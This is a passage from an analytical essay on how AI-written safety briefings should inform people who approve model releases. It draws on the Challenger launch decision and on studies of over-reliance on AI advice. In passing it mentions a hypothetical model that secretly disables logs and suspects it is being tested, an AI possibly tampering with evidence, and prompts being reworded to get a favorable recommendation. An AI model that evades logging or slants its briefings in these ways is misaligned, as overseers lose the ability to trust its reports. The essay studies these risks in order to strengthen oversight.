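On the second call, Thiokol's position was clear. Its engineers began presenting their charts at about 8:45 pm, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, ended with a written recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that the real argument began only when the conclusions and recommendations came up. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, did not accept the reasoning, and testified that he had been concerned about a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old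 ones. Those flights were reassuring in the same way as ten lucky releases. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

At that point the recommendation was working, since even an official who strongly disagreed with it would not override it. Then Thiokol withdrew it. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision. At about 11 pm Thiokol recommended launching, and Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the booster work,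 signed and faxed it.

Challenger broke apart soon after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but on the evening before the launch had found itself trying to prove that it was not. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer".

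The officials in charge of the launch knew nothing about the dispute. Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle program, late that night. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but Mulloy did not mention the argument with Thiokol. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold, but he also saw Kilminster's signed fax, which reassured him.

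The easiest way to overcome a recommendation to halt may therefore be to get its author to change it. At Thiokol, that took half an hour and pressure from an important customer. With an AI, somebody could reword the request until it recommended proceeding, and the approver might never see the earlier answers. To prevent this, a company would have to save the first recommendation and send it to the approver along with any later one.

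It also matters who hears about an override, because a halt is easy to override if the person doing it doesn't have to tell anyone. NASA had already placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the seals. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor his superior knew.

Challenger does not show that a recommendation works better than evidence. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, including the earlier damage to the seals and Thiokol's first recommendation. A plain account of the damage might have been enough to stop the launch if it had reached them. Kilminster's fax, arguably the most harmful document that night, was a recommendation. He wrote that Thiokol supported the launch but did not mention that its engineers had objected. Under the Army's rules for staff studies,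 the engineers could have attached a nonconcurrence to it.

### Can an AI do the adviser's job?

Readers of army staff papers, medical guidelines and launch reviews can question the human advisers behind them and hold them responsible. Lerch's final test for a staff officer was whether he would sign the paper himself and stake his "professional reputation on its being right". On the night before the Challenger launch, McDonald told NASA officials that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside its tested range. The prospect of having to answer for a decision gives a person a strong reason to be careful. An AI has no career to lose, and nobody knows whether the prospect of being replaced would make it more careful.

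Accountability did not prevent the Challenger disaster, however. Thiokol's managers had reputations to protect, but they also wanted to keep NASA as a customer. An AI has no job to lose, so it might be more willing to recommend a halt. But the company that wants to release the model may also have trained the AI and written its instructions, which could unintentionally bias it toward recommending release.

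An AI can take more questions than any human adviser. The approver can ask it at any hour what it would recommend if the threshold were 55%, or have it make the best case for the opposite decision. Staff can ask it the same question 100 times and see how often the answer changes. But they cannot be sure that its explanation describes how it reached the recommendation. It may also answer too readily, giving a number when it has no data to support one. When someone on the second call asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said honestly that he had no data to do it with, even though this weakened his case.

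An approver can test an AI's argument by questioning it, but this is a poor way to find out whether to trust the AI's judgment. An engineer can check a claim that a route around the filter is open, but there is no comparable check for a claim that the risk is acceptable on balance. When a human adviser makes that kind of claim, the approver relies partly on knowing the person.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that organisations act as the author of their safety cases and take responsibility for them. A developer could apply this to AI-written briefings by having a named person, or a committee such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, adopt the recommendation before it reaches the approver. Whoever adopts it would have to check enough of the work to be willing to defend it, which would use up some of the time the AI saved. If nobody will adopt the recommendation, the approver should treat it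 as one more piece of analysis.

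## Recommendations that come late, come in opposed pairs or can only say stop

Some designs fall between a briefing that recommends a decision and one that doesn't. A company can withhold the AI's recommendation until the approver has reached a view, or ask for two briefings, one arguing for release and one against. It can write the decision rule beforehand and have the AI check only whether the model meets it. It can let the AI recommend against release but never for it, or get the recommendation from a different system than the one that summarized the evidence. Researchers have tested delayed recommendations several times, though apparently never on people who approve AI models. The other designs have had little or no direct testing.

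### Deciding before the recommendation arrives

A provisional decision is the approver's own view, written down before the AI's recommendation appears. For Larch, the procedure could go like this:

1. The approver looks through some of the test results and the attackers' notes, then reads the evidence-only briefing.
2. The approver writes down whether to release Larch, hold it or order more tests, and gives the main reasons.
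3. The approver opens the AI's recommendation, which the AI wrote without seeing that answer.
4. The approver makes the final decision and explains any change.

Showing the recommendation only after the approver has written down their own judgment protects mainly against anchoring. An approver who has already written "wait for the repair" will treat a recommendation to proceed as a disagreement to resolve rather than as a starting point.

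The test results come first because a summary can anchor people too. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading an AI summary and customers' reviews, in either order. Whichever they read first anchored their opinion, and only the reviews could change an opinion they had already formed. Shopping is very different from AI safety, but reading the test results first takes an approver little extra effort.

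The AI should not see the approver's provisional decision, because it might adapt its recommendation to fit. An AI that knows the approver wants to release Larch may find reasons to agree. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models on published hospital cases and treats a doctor's reasoning as able to change the AI's later advice, for better or worse.

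*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before they take advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in taste. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

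When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if the design slowed them down. The three ways of slowing people down did not differ significantly, so answering first had no clear advantage over a short wait. When the AI was wrong, even the slowed-down group found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI on the same meals.

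Over all the meals, the two groups did about equally well, at 56% and 57%. If slowing people down helped when the AI was wrong but made no difference on average, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, performance in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. So forced reflection probably raised under-reliance slightly, although the experiment did not test for that.

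Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, against 96%. Those gaps are small for a study of 19 people, but they fit the pattern from the meals, with slightly less over-reliance and slightly more under-reliance among those who answered first.

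Radiologists who answered first spent about as much time per image as those who did not, averaging 191 seconds against 189. But they found the AI useful on 17% of images, against 36% for the others, and rated it much lower for speed. Approvers who feel the same way may start writing perfunctory answers, such as "release, probably", to get the step over with.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, did find a difference in time. In their main comparison, 316 people spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a poorer but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. With timers on the screen, people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle, while those who answered first took 55. Those who saw the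 advice first also followed bad advice more often (59% of the time against 44%), though accuracy was similar in the two groups. Without timers, neither speed nor over-reliance differed significantly.

A company could also slow approvers down by giving them the analysis in pieces. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked 284 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. Everyone saw a prediction from a simple AI model. Some also saw GPT-4's comments on how each fact in the case might have led to that prediction, either all at once or one at a time in random order. Neither format significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

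In a follow-up, Li and colleagues had an algorithm estimate the right answer and then show the comments most likely to lead the person to it. This raised accuracy and cut over-reliance, and on the income task people needed about three comments per case instead of five. Under-reliance did not fall significantly compared with the other ways of helping people. The method would be a bad choice for a safety briefing, because selecting evidence to lead people to an answer is a hidden recommendation, and Li and colleagues warn that somebody could use the same method to manipulate decisions.

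### How much time would an approver save?

| Experiment | Time per case | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: advice at once, or after a delay or a first answer | No comparison | 64% at once, 48% later | Probably slightly higher with later advice |
| Fogliato and colleagues: advice at once, or after a first answer | 189 and 191 seconds | Lower after a first answer | Slightly higher after a first answer |
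| Swaroop and colleagues, with timers: advice at once, or after a first answer | 41 and 55 seconds | 59% and 44% | Not measured |
| Swaroop and colleagues, without timers | 76 and 79 seconds | 41% and 36%, not a significant difference | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues: comments all at once or in sequence | No comparison | No significant change | No significant change |

The percentages in the table count every case in which people agreed with bad advice, including mistakes they would have made alone, so they overstate over-reliance in the strict sense.

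The clearest time saving is 14 seconds on a timed puzzle, where answering first took about a third longer. A provisional decision probably wouldn't lengthen a three-day review by the same proportion, which would be a day. The puzzles fitted on one screen, and people who answered first had to solve each one without help. An approver has to read the evidence in any case, so writing down a provisional decision might add an hour.

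The experiments also leave out the time that a recommendation could save by showing an approver what to check first. Participants worked through many short cases in a row with little at stake, whereas an approver makes a few decisions a year and can call a meeting, ask for another test or wait a day before deciding. The trauma teams that Mastrianni and colleagues studied work in conditions more like the timed puzzles than a model release.

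Being quick is not always good, either. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, timed doctors on 82 difficult hormone disorders. Working without AI, the one senior specialist averaged 446 seconds per case and got 66% right. Doctors in training averaged 254 seconds and got 23% right. The senior specialist also slowed down much more on harder cases than the trainees did.

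Hurrying may also become a habit. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people alternated between puzzles with and without timers. Once they had worked with a timer, they kept up about the same pace without one. A company that rushes its approvers through several releases may not get careful reviews again just by allowing more time for the next one.

### Do people defend their first answer?

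The main objection to provisional decisions is that people get attached to them. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose themselves, lists four things that strengthen confirmation bias (the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes): a firm commitment to the first belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems trustworthy, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion. An approver who has just written "release" about a borderline model, at a company that needs the revenue, is subject to at least three of these.

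Fogliato and colleagues' study of radiologists supports the objection. Radiologists who made their findings before seeing the AI's answers changed only 70 of 10,560 findings afterwards. They switched to the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

In other studies, people changed their minds much more easily. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), Chen, Luo and Sra had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's answer. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases, or 42%. The five junior specialists in Huang and colleagues' study corrected between 35% and 47% of their mistakes after seeing the AI's diagnosis. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had already made a forecast gave an AI's advice about 55% to 65% of the weight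 in their final forecast, though the estimates are imprecise.

A likely explanation is that people keep their answers when they trust themselves about as much as the AI. The radiologists were doing their daily work, and the AI was only a little more accurate than they were. The junior specialists were dealing with rare diseases, on which the AI was right 57% of the time and doctors at their level were right only 35% of the time. An approver may be like the junior specialists when judging technical results and like the radiologists when judging whether the risk is worth taking.

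The greater danger may be that people change their minds for bad reasons. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who had been right gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). They followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. Their scores still rose from 65% to 68% because the AI was usually right, but the AI alone scored 77.5%.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, show that a wrong recommendation can undo a good first answer. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, against 37% of those who saw it first. After the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43% of them were right, which was not significantly better than the other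 group. A second experiment with 260 people ended the same way.

Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's verdict, but by subtraction another 32 finished on "medium", although the witnesses' accounts clearly pointed one way. An approver might likewise turn a well-founded "halt" into "release with conditions" after reading the AI's recommendation to proceed.

For this reason, a company should keep the provisional decision on file even when the approver abandons it. Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third party examine disagreements between the person and the AI. At an AI company, somebody other than the approver could review the case whenever the provisional decision and the recommendation differ. This review would help with both stubborn and pliable approvers, and it would add no work when the two agree.

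### Two briefings that argue against each other

In an opposed pair, two AI systems start with the same test results. One writes the best honest case for releasing the model, and the other writes the best honest case for holding it back. Each then reads the other's draft and adds a short reply. The approver gets both at equal length, in random order. For Larch, they might begin like this:

> Release Larch on the planned date. It scored below the danger threshold, and the filter stopped 97% of harmful requests. Testers know of only one open route around the filter, and engineers can close it within 14 days.

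> Do not release Larch yet. Its true score could be as high as 65%, and better tools might raise it. For up to two weeks, anyone who found the open route could reliably get past the filter.

Both passages in an opposed pair are accurate, but each leaves out what the other relies on. An approver can't simply agree with the briefing, because it presents both sides. The Army's nonconcurrence has a similar purpose, but the commander sees one only if somebody objects, whereas an opposed pair always includes the objection.

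Opposed recommendations can make an easy decision look close, because a capable AI can write a decent case for halting a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one. If the AI also says which case is stronger, it is again recommending a decision. The pair can also leave out a third option. Neither passage above mentions waiting two weeks for the repair, which may be the best choice. A company could ask for one briefing per option, but the approver would then have even more to read.

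Reading two arguments and resolving them takes time. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people spent longer on each decision when a second opinion from a peer often disagreed with the AI. The order may matter too, since Wang and colleagues' shoppers anchored on the first thing they read. The approver should therefore get the two briefings in random order, which stops the company from always favoring one side but doesn't remove the anchoring. Google DeepMind has tested AI help that presents both sides, but not on release decisions, and nobody seems to have tested giving an approver two full, opposed briefings.

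### Rules that people write in advance

A company can also decide how much risk to accept before it has a result to argue about. Before testing starts, people choose the criteria and write down what follows if the model meets them or fails them. After the tests, the AI reports only which criteria the model meets, with the evidence. The approver applies the rule, or overrides it and explains why in writing. Suppose the company had agreed to release Larch only if it met all four of these:

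| Criterion | Result | AI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Larch solves fewer than 60% of intrusion tasks | 58%, plausibly 51% to 65% | Unclear |
| The filter stops at least 95% of harmful requests | 97% | Met |
| No known route around the filter is open | One is open | Not met |
| Larch secretly switches off logs in fewer than 2 of 1,000 tasks | 4 of 1,000, plausibly 1 to 10 | Unclear |

Larch stays on hold. The AI has made no judgment about acceptable risk, and an approver who wants to release the model cannot lower the standard without leaving a record. This design also requires the least work from the approver on the day of the decision, because people have done most of the thinking beforehand.

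The result in the first row depends on how the rule is worded. Larch would have met a rule that required it to *score* below 60%, but would have failed one that required the whole plausible range to lie below 60%. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which is required, or the AI will decide while filling in the table.

A rule also covers only what its authors thought of. Larch often suspected that it was in a test, which casts doubt on the last row, but no criterion covers this. The company could let the AI add other concerns underneath, but the approver would then have to use some judgment to weigh them. OpenAI accepts this by letting its Safety Advisory Group look beyond the test scores.

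Companies can also abandon a rule, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Requiring board approval for any change to the criteria after testing begins would make it harder to abandon a rule in a hurry. None of the experiments above tests whether approvers decide better with a rule they cannot easily change.

### An AI that can only recommend stopping

A company might let the AI recommend a halt or more tests but never a release. The AI first writes the evidence-only briefing. If it thinks the evidence justifies stopping, it then recommends a halt or a particular test and explains what would remove its objection. Otherwise it adds a fixed sentence saying that it makes no recommendation and that the lack of one is not an endorsement. The approver can overrule a halt but has to tell the board.

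An AI that can only recommend stopping can still restrain an approver who is under pressure to release, but the approver can't cite its recommendation to justify a release. The AI also can't cause a false approval by wrongly recommending release.

An AI that can only recommend stopping can still cause needless halts. An approver who has overruled three needless recommendations to stop may not read the fourth carefully. The number of needless halts a company should tolerate depends on how accurate the AI is and how much worse a false approval would be.

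A more basic problem is that approvers will learn to read the fixed sentence as permission. Fogliato and colleagues' X-ray tool shows how this can happen. The tool put a red triangle beside a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start identified 48% of the findings it rated at 60% to 65% confidence, but only 20% of those it rated at 55% to 59%. They could see the confidence figures, which hardly differed, so the triangle or its absence seems to have swayed them. Among radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, the shares were 40% and 25%.

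An AI that could only recommend a halt would have a similar cutoff. If it came very close to recommending a halt for Larch, the approver would see the same sentence as for a harmless model. The company could require the AI to say how close it came, but then "not close" would act as a recommendation to proceed. No wording avoids this problem entirely, but it would help if the approver made a provisional decision before learning whether the AI objected.

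The option to recommend more tests may be the most useful part of the design. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer questions when they were unsure, but they almost stopped declining once they could consult an AI. This also happened when the experimenters paid them 10 cents for each right answer and took 10 cents for each wrong one. An approver with an AI's help may likewise feel ready to decide when it would be more sensible to wait for better evidence. A recommendation to test Larch with other tools would remind them that they can wait. There appears to be no experiment on whether this would work, or on advisers that can only recommend stopping.

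### A recommendation from a second system

One AI can summarize the evidence while another recommends what to do. The second should get the original test results, and neither should see the other's work. A staff member then lists any facts on which the two differ, and the approver reads the summary, then the list, then the recommendation.

If separate systems write the summary and the recommendation, the one writing the summary has no reason to slant it to fit the recommendation. Comparing the two can also expose gaps. If the recommendation relies on the four cases in which Larch switched off a log, and the summary never mentions them, the approver learns that the summary is incomplete. A mismatch could also reveal that one of the systems has tampered with the evidence.

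How much protection a second system gives depends on how different it is from the first. Two models from the same company, trained in much the same way, will probably miss some of the same things, and the approver may take their agreement as confirmation. A model from another developer would be better, though the company would have to show its confidential results to a competitor's system. Either way, the company has to pay for the analysis twice, and someone has to spend time on each disagreement.

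Li and colleagues used two systems differently. One made the prediction, and GPT-4 explained how the facts might support it, whether or not it was correct. They told GPT-4 in its instructions that the study was "aimed at enhancing human trust in AI system advice". Unsurprisingly, GPT-4 did not help people catch the first system's mistakes.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* comes closer, since its participants got forecasts from two AI advisers after making their own. They gave the advisers' forecasts 37% and 28% of the weight and their own 35%. With a single AI adviser, they had given their own forecasts between 35% and 45%. The second adviser therefore took weight mostly from the first rather than from the person, which is mildly encouraging. But both advisers gave forecasts, whereas here one system would supply facts and the other would recommend a decision. No study seems to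 have tested that division of work directly.

A company could run its own simple test before relying on the design. Staff could plant errors in an old model's results, as Stein suggests doing with human reviewers, and see how often both systems miss the same ones.

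## Experiments that compare evidence with a stated verdict

Both sides agree that a wrong recommendation can mislead an approver and that a right one can help, but they disagree about which effect is larger. Researchers can compare the two effects by giving some people only the evidence and others the same evidence with a verdict, meaning a stated answer such as "this sentence is false" or "this patient needs blood". Some of the verdicts have to be wrong so that the experiment can measure how much wrong verdicts mislead people.

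Few experiments compare exactly these two things. In some, everyone with AI help sees a verdict, so nobody gets the evidence alone. In one, the verdict is never wrong. Most also ask participants about facts, so their verdicts are more like findings ("Larch has crossed the threshold") than recommendations ("release Larch"). The AI told people what to do only in the experiments with pilots and trauma clinicians.

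### Pilots flying into ice

In a 2001 flight-simulator experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in which they ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display with information about the icing, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding to it. On some approaches, the aid gave inaccurate information.

When the information was accurate, both status and command displays helped pilots handle the ice better. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they used command displays or were unfamiliar with that kind of icing. The experimenters concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless an aid is perfectly reliable.

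This supports the case against recommendations, but it isn't strong evidence for briefings that present only raw results. A status display reports a finding, and wrong findings did harm too. An AI that wrongly reported that engineers had closed a route around Larch's filter could mislead an approver without recommending anything. The groups were also very small, and a pilot in icing has far less time to check an aid than an approver has to check a briefing.

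### Google DeepMind's fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the experiment closest to AI oversight. People checked 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in reply to users. Trained raters had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker did the same job by splitting each sentence into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, explaining what they showed and giving a verdict. It was right about 88% of the time, compared with about 75% for people recruited online who worked without its help.

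The main comparison covers only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI got 60.5% of these right, less than people did on their own. This makes the test more relevant to approvers, whose judgment matters most when the answer isn't obvious.

The researchers ran ten conditions with about 72 different people in each. One group had no AI help, though they could search the web, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work:

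- The simplest displays showed only the AI's search results, or the results with the quotations it had selected as evidence.
- Other displays showed the verdict alone, or the verdict with the AI's confidence in it.
- The fullest displays combined the evidence, the AI's reasoning and the verdict, with or without the confidence.
- A two-sided display showed one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

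People who saw search results and evidence got 73.3% of the sentences right, compared with 67.3% for people with no help. (One chart's caption gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but 67.3% fits the rest of the results.) This was the only display that was significantly better than no help, but it was significantly better than only two of the other displays, the two-sided one and the verdict with confidence. It did not differ significantly from the verdict alone or from the fullest displays.

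The differences are much clearer when the sentences the AI got right are separated from those it got wrong. When the AI was right, evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 62% without evidence and 64% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Showing evidence, reasoning and a verdict together had a much stronger effect in both directions. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, to 86%, when the verdict was right, and fell by about 16 points, to about 45%, when it was wrong. The 45% figure is a rough calculation from the published averages. Because the AI was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, most of the gains and losses canceled out.

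A verdict with confidence but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. The verdict alone did not, though it significantly improved accuracy when the verdict was right. Perhaps people treat a bare "inaccurate" as a suggestion, while reasons or a percentage make it look already checked. If so, explaining a recommendation in a briefing could make a mistaken recommendation more dangerous.

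People did worst with the two-sided display, at 64.9%, although that was not significantly below the unaided group. The display neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides. The result is discouraging for opposed briefings, but a fair test would need shorter and better arguments.

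To encourage care, the researchers also offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of their answers right. People still over-relied on the combination of evidence, reasoning and verdict. A few pounds or dollars is a small incentive compared with responsibility for a dangerous model, but the result is a reason to doubt that higher stakes alone would prevent over-reliance.

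Jain and colleagues later invited the same pool of people to take part again. By then, many had more experience of checking facts. On the 280 difficult sentences, people without help now got 74.1% right. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%, a statistically significant fall.

Practised raters probably gained nothing from the evidence because they could now find it themselves with a quick web search. An approver deciding about Larch can't do that and depends on others to run the tests and summarize thousands of results. The harm from the fullest display is more likely to carry over to approvers, because it affected people who were already fairly good at the task.

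### How much does a wrong verdict cost?

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions a specific effort, so "good job" would not count. Participants judged 20 responses without help and 20 in each of four conditions with an AI's verdict. One condition showed only the verdict, and the others added written reasons, highlighted words or both. The AI was right 80% of the time.

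Seeing only the verdict raised the tutors' accuracy from 75% to 79% when the verdict was right and lowered it from 48% to 34% when it was wrong. The other participants' accuracy changed more, rising from 78% to 87% with a right verdict and falling from 46% to 25% with a wrong one. For the tutors, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy about three times as much as a right one raised it, and for the others about two and a half times as much. Right verdicts were four times as common, so overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 69.6% to 70.3% for the tutors and from 71.4% to 74.2% for the others.

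Adding written reasons made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, and people took 10 to 12 seconds per response, compared with 6 or 7 when they saw only the verdict. This fits the DeepMind results, although none of the tutoring conditions provided evidence without a verdict.

Part of the imbalance arises because a right verdict can only help people who would otherwise have been wrong, while a wrong one can only hurt people who would otherwise have been right. Where the AI was right, the tutors had been right 75% of the time without it, so it could raise their accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. Where it was wrong, they had been right 48% of the time without it, so it could lower their accuracy by up to 48 points.

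The reverse happens on a task that people can hardly do alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people difficult puzzles that asked for the missing part of a pattern. Those working alone solved 24.6%. Four other groups saw an AI's answer, which was right 60% of the time, either by itself or with one of three kinds of extra information. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from each other. Because people working alone failed about three puzzles in four, a wrong answer from the AI could do little to lower their score. But even in the best group, people found the right answer in only 37.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

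Cohen and colleagues also found that an explanation can help people catch an AI's mistakes. They gave 80 people logic questions from the admission test for American law schools, along with answers from an AI that was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. Those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes.

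A logic question contains everything readers need to check an explanation of its answer step by step. A fact-checker's reasoning depends on sources that the reader may not open, and the reasons for releasing Larch depend partly on how much risk is acceptable. An explanation may therefore help an approver find a mistake in how the briefing uses the test results, but probably not in its judgment about risk.

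In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people two answers instead of one. They used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. The questions covered subjects such as reading, science and spotting a deceptive AI. People got 28.4% right without help. Another 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and got 38.3% right, about the same as the model alone.

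When the model's main answer was right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 points. When it was wrong, people still adopted it 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues call over-reliance. But they did no worse on those questions than people working alone, getting 25% right compared with 19%. Without the suggestions, they would probably have given a different wrong answer. The second suggestion may not have done much to make people consider other answers, because they tended to settle on the first and ignore the second even when it was right.

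The three studies that reported results separately for right and wrong AI answers, and also tested people without help, show how much the effect varies:

| Study and display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: evidence only | 71% without help, 79% with it | 62% without help, 64% with it |
| Jain and colleagues: evidence, reasoning and verdict | 71% without help, 86% with it | 62% without help, about 45% with it |
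| Chen and colleagues: verdict only, tutors | 75% without help, 79% with it | 48% without help, 34% with it |
| Chen and colleagues: verdict only, others | 78% without help, 87% with it | 46% without help, 25% with it |
| Xu and colleagues: two suggested answers | 44% without help, 61% with it | 19% without help, 25% with it |

Wrong verdicts do not consistently do more harm than right ones do good. They did more harm in the tutoring experiment, the two effects were about equal in the DeepMind experiment, and Xu and colleagues found a gain from right verdicts but no loss from wrong ones. The harm depends heavily on how often people would have been right without the AI, so a capable approver has more to lose from a wrong verdict than one who would have been guessing.

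### Doctors who did better with a recommendation

The best evidence on the other side comes from the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues. They recruited 35 clinicians from six American healthcare organizations and showed them 12 simulated cases of injured children, all based on real cases. For each case, the clinicians decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. The researchers excluded one clinician who had trouble with the videos, which left 816 decisions.

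A voice described each case for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had 30 more seconds. In three cases they had no AI help. In three others, a display collected the important information as the voice reported it and highlighted anything abnormal. In the remaining six, the same display also showed recommendations once the voice finished. Nine of the 12 recommendations that each clinician could receive were right.

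The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with both the information and the recommendations as without AI. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, is 1.21 to 2.70. The odds were 1.26 times as high with the information alone as without AI, but the interval is 0.79 to 1.98, so the information alone may not have helped. Clinicians took about the same time to decide in all three conditions.

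The timing of the answers raises doubt about whether this result favors briefings with recommendations. Clinicians often decided while the voice was still talking. In the cases with recommendations, the answers they settled on before any recommendation appeared were already right 64% of the time. At the same stage, the figure was 56% in the cases without AI and 55% in the cases with information alone.

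Until the voice finished, the two AI displays offered the same kind of help, so the recommendations can't have caused the early gap of nine points. Part of that gap may come from how the answers were counted, because clinicians who later changed a wrong answer no longer appear among the early answers. But too few clinicians changed their answers to explain all of it. Some of the apparent benefit of the recommendations is therefore probably due to chance or to differences between the cases.

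The recommendations also rarely changed clinicians' answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. After seeing a right recommendation, clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 15 of 203 decisions. After seeing a wrong one, they switched to a wrong answer in 2 of 71. Accuracy did not differ detectably between decisions with right and wrong recommendations. This is reassuring about the harm from wrong recommendations, but hard to reconcile with the idea that the content of the advice produced the improvement.

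A recommendation may also help by making people stop and think. One emergency physician said the AI's disagreement was useful even when the AI was wrong, because it forced a second look. Twelve clinicians said they had ignored the recommendations. A surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data", which is also the main objection to letting an AI recommend a release.

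### Do people read the evidence?

An evidence-only briefing works only if the approver thinks about the evidence. Two experiments suggest that people think more about the evidence when the AI gives them less of the answer.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. The AI gave explanations such as "avocados are a significant source of fat". In the first experiment, 251 people saw the recommended meal and the explanation together. In the second, 268 people answered first and then saw both. In the third, 221 people saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it pointed to.

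The researchers scored improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who rose from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. With AI help, the average score was 0.34 when people saw the recommendation and explanation together, 0.39 when they answered first, and 0.42 when they saw only the explanation. Each person also answered some questions without AI help, and the average scores on those were lower, between 0.11 and 0.18, so all three designs worked. The small lead for explanations alone may not be real, because the scores come from separate experiments.

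The designs differed more in what people learned. On later questions, people in the third experiment did significantly better on nutritional facts that the AI had explained than on facts for which they had only been told whether their earlier answer was right. The other two designs showed no such advantage. The researchers repeated the third experiment with a new group and got the same result. People apparently remembered an explanation only if they had to use it to reach an answer.

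If approvers learn in the same way, working through evidence-only briefings may make them better at judging models, while those who read recommendations may still depend on the AI after ten releases. The meal experiments tested this idea under favorable conditions, though, because the AI was always right and its explanation almost revealed the answer. A list of Larch's test results points to a decision much less clearly. People who enjoy hard thinking also learned more from explanations alone than people who don't.

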